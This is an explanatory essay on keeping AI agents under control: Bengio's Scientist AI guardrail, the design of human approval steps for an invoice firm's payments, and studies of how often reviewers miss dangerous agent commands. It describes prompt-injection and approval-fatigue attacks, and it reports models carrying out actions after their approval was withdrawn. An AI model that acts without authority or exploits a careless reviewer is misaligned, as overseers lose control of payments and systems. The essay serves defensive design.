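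In one of the paper's examples, a number starts at zero and moves up or down one step at a time, and the published prediction affects the odds. A fully consequence-invariant predictor could not steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because up and down are interchangeable at the start and it would have to steer equally towards −5. It could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the outcome having an equally likely counterpart. The paper requires consequence invariance only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors.

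### The code around the predictor

Any agency the system needs comes from a scaffold, which is code around the predictor that people can read and audit. The scaffold sends questions to the predictor, uses other tools and decides whether to release each answer. Before releasing an answer, it also gets the predictor's estimates of how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld.

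The rule compares them using log-odds. If the harm has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α compared with abstaining.

Suppose the threshold α is 1. An answer that would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3% raises the log-odds by about 1.10, so the scaffold withholds it. An answer that would raise the probability from 10% to 20% raises the log-odds by only about 0.81, so the scaffold releases it, even though it adds 50 times as many percentage points of risk. A designer should therefore consider the starting risk when choosing the threshold. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. If a doctor needs an answer urgently, withholding it might cause harm, and Bengio and colleagues say such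 cases need a separate analysis.

### What the safety theorem proves

The 2026 paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a limit the designers set. That limit applies to the whole period of use, whereas α applies to each answer.

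Bengio and colleagues get the result by sorting all possible predictors into bands by their distance from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. The probability of having a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R at every step of training. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

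The proof is short because the theorem assumes the hardest part, which is that a finite C exists. The result is reassuring only if both C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be calculated directly in practice. They argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

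The paper illustrates this with a mental-health chatbot. Suppose the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before the chatbot caused severe harm. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper says this number is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice the errors might well be related. For example, a predictor that wrongly classified flattery as harmless could make the same mistake in every conversation. A more technical version of the argument in an appendix also becomes weaker if the harmful errors are of a kind that predictors commonly make.

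Researchers could test the claim that R is small by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. An ideal predictor would also have to be safe behind the guardrail, and it might not be, because many individually acceptable answers can add up to a large risk. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, even the ideal predictor may underestimate it. The paper also sets out the requirements for a method of separating claims from facts in the training data, but doesn't provide a finished method.

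*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, announces the result and concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem only limits the risk from a predictor's hidden goals. The argument for accuracy rests on separate assumptions and holds only as data and computing power grow. A guardrail that withholds answers also makes a system less useful, however accurate the predictor is.

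Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and the design of a full agent. They also leave out prompt injection and systems in which several predictors interact. The exclusion of honest mistakes matters most to the invoice firm, because a single wrong estimate could send €8,400 to the wrong account. The theorem wouldn't protect the firm from that loss even if every assumption held.

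### Objections to a disinterested predictor

A system that aims for accurate predictions might try to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that this wouldn't improve its training score, which depends on a fixed set of data that later events can't change.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a trusted system forecasts that a share price will fall, investors may sell and cause the fall. Sometimes each of several forecasts would come true if published, so the choice of forecast determines what happens. In the proposed design, the scaffold makes this choice using written criteria, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. The people who write the criteria therefore have some control over events, but an auditor can read the criteria.

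A harder objection is that a model may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. The 2026 paper requires the explainer to state its reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor estimates whether each of them is true. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion should then produce inconsistent probabilities, which the training penalises. But Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, since a network may be unable to put some of its knowledge into words. Something inside it could also pursue a goal while giving coherent explanations. They think such a network would be rare, for the same reasons they think R is small.

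### Competing with agents

In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address the objection that a competitive system must search for information, run programs and carry out experiments, which looks like the work of an agent. They answer that the scaffold or a person can do these things while the predictor remains non-agentic. They allow a tool call only if it makes the answer to the current question more accurate, and the result may enter the predictor only as information. If developers train another component to choose the tool calls, they should reward it for accuracy and not for its effects on the world. Under these rules, a system could look up an exchange rate to estimate what an invoice is worth, but developers could not train a component to send whatever messages make suppliers stop complaining.

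This is a good answer to the claim that a non-agentic predictor can't be part of a system that acts. But it leaves open whether such a system could keep up with agents that learn directly from the results of their actions. Gwern thinks this kind of learning is what makes agents better, and Bengio and colleagues don't let the predictor learn this way.

Agents are now in general use, as Gwern's economic argument predicted. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio agreed that agents are what the world is "demanding and building". Karnofsky's view that tools should be the default looks worse in hindsight, as does Drexler's 2019 forecast, cited by Gwern, that narrow tools would win economically.

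However, the success of agents doesn't show that every component of a system has to be an agent. Even in an agent, ordinary software usually runs the tool calls. Customers want software that finishes the job, but the component that estimates the risk of a payment doesn't need a goal of its own, and neither does the program that holds the bank key.

The evidence on whether agents are more intelligent is mixed. Language models learned a great deal just by predicting text, which supports Drexler. But companies then train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Companies presumably wouldn't pay for this if it didn't make the models more useful, which supports Gwern. LawZero plans to test the question more directly by training small models from scratch with the Scientist AI method and comparing them with ordinary models of the same size and training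 data.

Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agent built from the predictor. It would choose actions by estimating how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes similar mathematical guarantees can cover it, but the July 2026 paper does not design such an agent or prove it safe. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warned that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. The planned agent would work in a similar way, so its safety would depend heavily on how well LawZero defines the safety goal.

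Critics also say that Scientist AI may come too late or cost too much, because the leading AI companies are advancing so quickly. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a model at the scale of the most advanced ones would cost billions. Bengio replied that Scientist AI can reuse existing network designs, training methods and much of the same data, and that a guardrail for other companies' agents could be useful early on. He admitted that success was not guaranteed, but said that he found even a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable and that it would be foolish to put all the money into one approach.

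This is a good argument for funding the research, but it doesn't make the research likely to finish in time. LawZero's quicker route is to train an existing open-weight model further so that it behaves like Scientist AI. According to Wiblin's summary, this gives up the mathematical guarantees. If the invoice firm is offered such a guardrail, it should ask how often the guardrail misses bad payments and blocks good ones, as it would with any other monitor.

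## Building the approval step

A guardrail can warn that a payment looks wrong, but it can't authorise one. An approval step gets that authority from a person. The model submits a proposal that fully describes an action, including its exact target and values. The proposal has no effect unless someone approves it.

Suppose the invoice firm receives an invoice for £4,180 from Calder Paper, a British supplier it has paid many times. The model writes a proposal to pay it, code checks the proposal's format and whether it is within the limits, and a database stores the checked proposal. The software then asks the finance manager for approval, links her answer to the stored proposal and checks that nothing relevant has changed. Finally, an ordinary program, the executor, sends the payment and records what happened.

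### Writing, checking and storing the proposal

The model fills in a form with the supplier, amount, invoice number and account. As in the fixed workflow, only the executor has the bank key. If the model's own software held the key, the model could skip the approval step. A key that the model can read may also end up in its answers or in a log.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe a gateway they built between agents and the services those agents use. The gateway runs on a separate machine and keeps the keys there. An agent sends the gateway a proposed call and gets back only a reference number for the pending approval. The firm also has to close other routes to the bank. The separation achieves very little if the model can run code on the computer where the executor stores its key.

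Code then compares the proposal with the purchase order and the supplier register, as before, and checks that every field is present and the invoice is still unpaid. The model's first attempt fails because the model swapped two digits and wrote £4,810. Without this check, the manager would have to catch errors that a program finds more reliably. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway also rejects any field it doesn't recognise, so a call can't carry an extra, unchecked instruction. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification lets a check allow an action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it, and the software that hosts the agent enforces the result.

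The corrected proposal goes into a store that accepts new versions but doesn't allow edits to existing ones. If a program could edit the proposal after the manager had read it, the executor might make a payment she hadn't approved.

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Number 20614, version 2 (version 1 had the wrong amount, £4,810) |
| Action | Send one bank payment |
| Amount | £4,180.00 |
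| From | The firm's sterling account |
| To | Calder Paper, entry 317 in the supplier register, revision 12 |
| Account | Full sort code and account number, ending 4471 |
| Evidence | Invoice CP-2291, purchase order 8830 and the delivery note, with a hash of each file |
| Proposed by | Invoice workflow, release 5.3 |
| Rule applied | Supplier payments, rule version 7 |
| Approver | Helen Marsh, finance manager |
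| Written and expires | Monday 10:02, Monday 17:00 |
| One-time number | A random 128-bit number |
| Can the firm undo it? | Not by itself. Its bank can ask for the money back but may not get it |

### Asking the right person

The software looks up which manager may approve this payment and sends the request to her by name. If it went to a shared finance mailbox, the record could show only that someone in the department clicked a button. When she is away, the request should go to a deputy the firm has named in advance.

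*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft internet standard, bars whoever starts an action from also approving it. It also allows rules that require several approvers. According to the draft, a signature proves that a key registered under the manager's name signed the request, but the firm still has to vouch that the key is hers.

If she doesn't answer, the software doesn't make the payment. Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval* documents a working approval gate in a chat application, which treats a closed window, a lost connection or two minutes of silence as a refusal. The application also tells the model that the user declined and that it should not call the tool again for this request. If silence counted as consent, a firm's riskiest payments would go through without review while its managers were on holiday. Under the safer rule, Calder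 Paper may get its money late, so the software should send reminders and bring in the deputy well before 17:00.

### What the approver should see

By default, the Spring gate displays a tool's name and arguments for approval. Many products display less, with a prompt such as "Allow this action?" A yes could then cover this one payment, every payment until the manager logs out, or all future payments to Calder Paper. The prompt also doesn't show whose authority she is lending. When she clicks "allow", she commits the firm's money through a key she never sees.

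A better question is "Pay £4,180.00 once from the firm's sterling account to Calder Paper, account ending 4471?" Approving similar future payments as well is a separate and larger grant of authority. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway offers this as a tick box, with a fixed recipient, a maximum amount, a limit on uses and an expiry. Even with these limits, the box raised one attack's success rate against a careless approver from 30% to 70% in their simulations, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

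The gateway, not the model, should write the approval card, based on the actual call. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers. In one hypothetical case, an agent emails a report to the user's boss, as asked, but secretly copies in a stranger. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the stranger, and all 15 refused it when they saw the gateway's card. Across all the attacks in the test, the models caught 30% from the agent's description and 98% from the gateway's card. With the gateway's card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

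*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval card for web browsers. The card takes the recipient and amount from the form that the browser is about to submit, and appears in a part of the window that the web page can't alter. On 24 test scenarios, it reduced the rate of successful attacks from at least 68% to zero with every model tested. A program played the part of the approver, so the experiment shows only that the card contains the information an approver needs.

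Even an accurate card may not show a problem that began several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy every invoice line into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks ordinary, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

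One proposed solution is to quote the user's original instruction, show the exact action, state its combined effect in one sentence and link that sentence to the recorded events behind it. In a test of this solution, 80 volunteers each saw one of four displays and decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
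|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them around the effect may also have helped, but the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Volunteers with the best display still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. If each payment took as long to review as these requests did, reviewing 2,000 a month would take about 18 hours with the best display and nine with the short description.

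The summary sentence also has to be accurate. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software, which works out the combined effect, missed about one in nine violations in a separate test, so the approver needs a way to open the evidence herself.

The card for Calder Paper should first show that £4,180.00 will leave the sterling account and go to the account ending 4471. "Set invoice 2291 to status 4" describes the same event, but only a programmer would understand it. Beside the payment details, the manager should see the invoice, the order and the delivery note, with the amount highlighted in each. The card should also show that version 1 had a different amount and that the receiving account is the one the firm used last time, and warn her that the firm may not be able to recover the money.

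The model may have written an explanation for the payment. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, an approver who believed whatever the agent wrote let through 54% of attacks even with the gateway's card, but 5% without the explanation. Language models acting as approvers did equally well with or without the explanation. The firm can leave it out, or put it behind a link and label it as the model's own account.

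### Tying the decision to one exact payment

When the manager clicks "Pay", the software must make sure that her approval applies only to this payment. It does this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing one digit of the amount produces a completely different hash, and designers choose functions for which nobody can feasibly find two records with the same hash. Before hashing, the software writes the payment's fields in a standard order and format so that different programs get the same hash for the same payment.

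The software calculates h = SHA-256(P), where P is the stored proposal and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The manager's phone then signs h together with her identifier, the one-time number and the expiry time. Before paying, the executor calculates the hash of the stored proposal again, and refuses to pay if the result isn't h or the signature doesn't match the manager's registered key. It uses the stored proposal and ignores any new copy the model sends.

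Without the hash, the record might show only that she approved "the invoice run", and a program could attach that approval to a different amount or account. European payment law already has a similar requirement. The FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) explains that a customer paying online must see the amount and the payee, and that the authorisation must be specific to that amount and payee. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a security guide for banks and developers, recommends cancelling an authorisation if the transaction data change.

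An approval also needs an expiry, because the firm's cash position and suppliers can change after the manager agrees. In Schrock's example, an approval lasts 15 minutes. The invoice firm pays suppliers in an afternoon batch, so its approvals need to last several hours.

Making each approval single-use guards against duplicate payments. If the executor sends the payment and loses the connection before the bank replies, it may try again, and a reusable approval would let it pay Calder Paper twice. The one-time number lets the executor recognise an approval it has already used. This works only if every program that can pay checks the same list of used numbers. Schrock notes that a receipt alone can't prove that no other program has used the approval.

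A signature doesn't prove that the manager saw the right card. Her phone signs the hash without displaying the payment, so she relies on the approval page to show the proposal that matches the hash. Kodathala and colleagues found that using a phone stopped no more attacks than a trustworthy card on the agent's own computer, but they didn't test attacks that tampered with that computer's display. A phone makes more sense when an attacker might control the computer, or when the firm may later have to prove the approval to an outsider.

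### If the bank details change after approval

The manager approves the payment at 11:15. At 13:30 a clerk receives an email with new bank details, apparently from Calder Paper, and updates the supplier register from revision 12 to revision 13. The executor starts the payment batch at 14:00.

If the proposal had named only the supplier, the executor would now look up the account and pay the new one. The hash would still match, because the proposal hasn't changed. The manager would have approved a payment to a familiar supplier, but the money would go to an account she had never seen. With the account number in the proposal, the executor would pay the old account. That is the right result if the email came from a fraudster, but not if Calder Paper has closed the account.

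A matching hash shows only that the proposal is the same. To check whether the facts behind it have changed, the executor compares the register revision in the proposal with the current one. The proposal has 12 and the register is now at 13, so the executor stops. The software then prepares version 3, which shows the old and new accounts side by side with the email that led to the change. Before deciding, the manager should call Calder Paper on a number the firm already had, because a fraudster would probably put their own number in the email.

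*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sets out conditions for this last check. The approval must still be in effect, the facts it depended on must be current, any earlier steps must be complete, the action must be exactly the one approved, and the task must not have been cancelled. All the evidence must also belong to the same approval.

Suppose the manager approves version 3, then calls the supplier, learns that the email was fake and withdraws her approval. Version 2 still has a live approval, and version 3 still has the current register revision. A program that checked for a live approval and a current revision separately would find both and might pay the fraudster, although no live approval covers that payment. The executor must check that the same version meets both conditions, and it should cancel version 2 as soon as it finds the register has changed.

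Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, an approval didn't cover what the software then did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

The firm shouldn't leave this check to the model. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held, then withdrew the approval or altered a condition partway through. Without a warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 25 of 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a timely notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one case and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. The models could have discovered the change with their own tools in 14 of the 36 cases, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of those.

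Even after the executor's check, the clerk briefly has time to edit the register before the payment goes out. The executor can prevent this by locking the supplier's entry until it has sent the instruction. For systems where separate services hold the approval and the data, Santos-Grueiro proposes a short-lived reservation that permits one exact action once. If the clocks are accurate to within a second, a 60-second reservation could remain usable for at most 62 seconds. A manager who withdrew her approval during that time might be too late to stop the payment.

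### Sending the payment and recording the result

Before sending the payment, the executor marks the approval as in use and includes the proposal number in the bank reference. If it crashes, it can look up payment 20614 with the bank when it restarts, to avoid paying twice or not at all. The executor should record that the bank accepted the instruction, which doesn't yet prove that Calder Paper has the money. The record also needs to include refusals, because approval software can mishandle those too. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found four public workflows that carried out an action after a person had rejected it.

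Software shouldn't carry out an action if it can't save the approval for it. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design decision for a web publishing system, describes a program that logged a warning and went ahead when it failed to record an approval. A person could approve a destructive action and the program would carry it out, with no record anywhere of who had approved it.

### One approval service for many agents

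So far the firm has one approval step for one workflow. If it adds agents for travel expenses and contract renewals, each team can write its own approval code, or they can all use a shared service. Cheng and Cheng (2026) argue for the shared service in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*. They compare it to earlier changes in business software, when companies moved data into separate databases in the 1970s and later separated out workflows and staff roles too.

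In this design, an agent sends the service a request with the proposed action and the relevant facts. The service decides whether a person needs to see it, finds the right person and contacts them by email, chat or another channel. The agent either checks back for the answer or gives the service an address to send it to. The answer records whether a person or a program made the decision, which an investigator would want to know. Without rewriting the agents, administrators can change when to ask, whom to ask, what kind of response to request and where to send the question.

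Cheng and Cheng expect this to reduce duplicated code, make rules more consistent and put all the decisions in one place for analysis. They also expect companies to need fewer approvals over time, because repeated approval of similar actions may show that a program can safely take them over. They report no experiments to support these expectations.

Other work gives some support to the first two ideas. Santos-Grueiro used the same checking code for several kinds of service, and it added less than a millisecond on average. In TYPO3's software, one screen checked that the approver had seen the latest version of a request and another did not, which shows how separate approval code can become inconsistent. The Spring gate already passes tools from outside suppliers through its own server so it can apply the same approval setting to them as to its own tools. These sources include no test of whether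 a shared service leads people to make better decisions. The idea of learning from past approvals is the weakest of the four, because a manager who approves everything without reading it would produce the same record as one who checks carefully and finds no problems.

The design also leaves too much to the agent. The agent decides when to contact the service, may supply the facts and the criteria for judging its own request, and carries on by itself once it has the answer. An agent misled by a malicious invoice could describe a new account as a familiar one or skip the request. The firm can fix this by having the shared service get the facts from the supplier register and by making the executor refuse any payment without a valid approval. *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards group BIAN, takes this approach. Its shared gate beneath all the agents blocks any action that lacks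 a valid token, whoever gave the instruction.

An outage in a shared approval service would stop payments, expenses and contracts at once, because unanswered requests are refused. An attacker who took control of the service could approve anything. The service also has to describe each kind of action in terms the approver understands, which requires the knowledge of the teams that work on payments and contracts. I would therefore share the storage, signing and expiry code first, and let each team design its own approval cards.

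### Human approval as an operating-system function

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose putting approval into the operating system, the software that controls what every other program on a computer can do. An agent would start with a manifest listing the data, tools and outside connections it needs and the points where a person must confirm. The system would give the agent only the functions on that list. For example, an agent that had not declared network access would have no network functions to call.

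One built-in function is called RequestHumanApproval. The system records who confirmed an action, what the confirmation covered and which version of the rules applied. A separate gateway holds the passwords and keys, and agents can reach the outside world only through it. An agent that skipped the approval request would therefore have no other way to reach the bank, the protection that Cheng and Cheng's design lacks.

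This protection depends on the manifest. If the manifest leaves out the confirmation point for payments, the function still exists, but nothing requires the agent to use it. Zhao and colleagues assume that manifests and approvals come from a trusted source, so someone other than the agent has to review them. AgenticOS is also only a concept. The paper reports no tests, and existing programs would need changes to run inside its restricted agent environment.

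The invoice firm can get much of the same separation with ordinary computers. It can run the executor on a server that the model's software can't log in to, and ask the bank to accept payment instructions only from that server.

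## How often human reviewers catch dangerous actions

With the bank key on a separate server, no payment leaves the invoice firm until the finance manager approves it. How much this protects the firm depends on how often she refuses the payments she should. Most measurements of how often reviewers do this come from software development, where programmers may approve an agent's commands dozens or hundreds of times a day.

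### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the programmer before it acts. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each risky command instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing the two modes.

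A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

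| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As Willison pointed out, 11% of the commands would still get past the classifier. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might read commands more carefully if they saw only the few that a classifier flagged as doubtful, but the experiment didn't test this.

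The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, the reflexive clicking that NIST calls consent fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't fully explain the approvals, because about 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it.

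With 1,053 people, chance could move the overall result by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger problem. The testers had nothing to lose if an agent deleted the code, because it wasn't theirs, and they were probably less careful than a programmer at work. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The result is good evidence that people can miss most dangerous commands, but a poor estimate of how many a finance manager would miss when her firm's money is at stake.

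Because each tester was tested on only one command, the results also don't show whether a seventh of the testers were reliably careful or all of them were careful about a seventh of the time. A firm should choose its reviewers better in the first case and change the job in the second.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The article gives no figure for how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic had found some of those cases because an employee refused the action, so people may have stopped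 actions that the classifier would have allowed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent stress test of auto mode.

### What people do in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This rate can't show whether people are paying attention unless one also knows how many requests they should have refused. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Testing reviewers with a planted dangerous command gives better evidence because the correct response is known.

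The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. A plan describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language. People may reject a safe plan because they want something different, but they evidently read it. People also object to finished work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that after they adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. Reviewers who approve single commands with little scrutiny may examine a plan or a finished program more closely.

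Many people avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have ever used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice permits almost any action.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do to their files. Some users supervise agents by interrupting them instead of approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned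 on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted their agents more often. Interrupting can work when a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but it would be less useful to the finance manager, who can't interrupt a payment that has already reached the bank.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety software had flagged all of these sessions, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

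The sessions weren't randomly assigned to the two modes. Auto mode didn't become the default until August, so anyone using it in May or June had chosen it. Anthropic had already advised that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. If people with access to live databases followed that advice, the manual sessions had more opportunities for serious harm, however well people reviewed them. But the auto mode sessions could instead have had more, since people who like to leave an agent alone may give it riskier work.

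Comparing only flagged sessions can also be misleading. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 60, and the safety software flags all 60 in each mode. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among them is 6%. If it flags 2,500 auto-mode sessions because it also picks up harmful attempts that the classifier blocked, the rate is 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. There is no evidence that this happened, but the percentages alone can't rule it out. The experiment with planted commands avoids both problems because people and the classifier judged the same commands.

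### When most requests are safe

People catch many more dangerous actions when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the game warned players to expect them. The average player caught 66% of the threats. Players missed 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands and 35% of commands that went beyond the task, for example by reading stored passwords and keys.

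The command that players missed most often, in 64.7% of cases, looked like a routine request to analyse a program, but the log just above the prompt showed that it would also send data to an outside server. Players could also be too cautious, and blocked a common command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

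Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. The people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or less than eight seconds each.

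| Test | Share of requests that people should have refused | Share of those that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planted command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Wauters, browser game | About 34% | 66% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, display arranged around the combined effect | 50% | 75.8% |

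The studies in the table differ too much in their tasks and participants to isolate the effect of bad requests' rarity on catch rates. But people caught by far the smallest share in Anthropic's experiment, where bad requests were rarest, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger once violations are rare. A buyer should therefore be wary of a vendor's catch rate from a test in which a third or half of the requests were bad.

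Suppose two fraudulent invoices out of 2,000 get past the invoice firm's other checks each month, or 24 a year. The finance manager would stop about 18 of them if she did as well as the volunteers with the best display, about three if she did as well as Anthropic's testers, and about one if she did as well as those testers did late in their sessions.

An outsider may also try to make the reviewer careless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, or to show a harmless-looking summary to someone who already trusts the software. A fraudster could send the firm dozens of dull but legitimate queries before sending a fraudulent one.

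### Why supervising a machine is difficult

Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine can do, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases when a person has to step in. A clerk who types in every invoice learns what Calder Paper usually charges. After a year of clicking "Pay", she may no longer notice when the amount is strange.

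Researchers also describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People tend to lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening in the system they supervise, when they change from doing a job to watching it. When a prompt appears, they have to judge one step in a process they haven't followed. This would explain why players in Wauters's game approved a command whose danger was visible in the log, since they had to connect the information in the log with the prompt.

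These explanations work on different timescales. Fatigue can build up within a session, whereas the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge takes much longer. A poor grasp of the situation or too much trust in the software can make a reviewer miss a dangerous action on the first prompt. Anthropic's experiment gives some support to the fatigue explanation, but fatigue doesn't account for the high failure rate early in the sessions. The experiment also doesn't separate automation bias from indifference to somebody else's code.

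Mitchell and colleagues support their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" with studies in which prolonged use of AI weakened people's attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the work. They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train models on approvals as a sign of good work, the models may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, making the next reviewer's job harder.

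The argument is plausible, but much of its evidence comes from related subjects, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, and from programmers' accounts of their own boredom. Evidence from programmers' actual work is less clear. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using coding agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as Mitchell and colleagues would predict. But the same happened in projects without agents, and developers who worked with agents tested their code slightly more. The study doesn't measure how people respond to permission prompts, so it doesn't refute the argument, but it shows how easily one could blame agents for a change that was happening anyway.

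### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues want software to deliberately slow reviewers down. It could prompt them to record their own decision before they see the agent's, or to state the assumption behind their approval. Better interfaces could group related actions into one review and use code to check whatever code can check. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also stop rewarding speed, and occasionally plant an error to see whether anyone notices. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike software that stops them relying on it too much.

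Better interfaces have the most experimental support so far. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly with a short description and 82% with the best display. The work also became more tiring, with a standard workload score rising from 27 to 43. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the best display, the same number as with an ordinary log.

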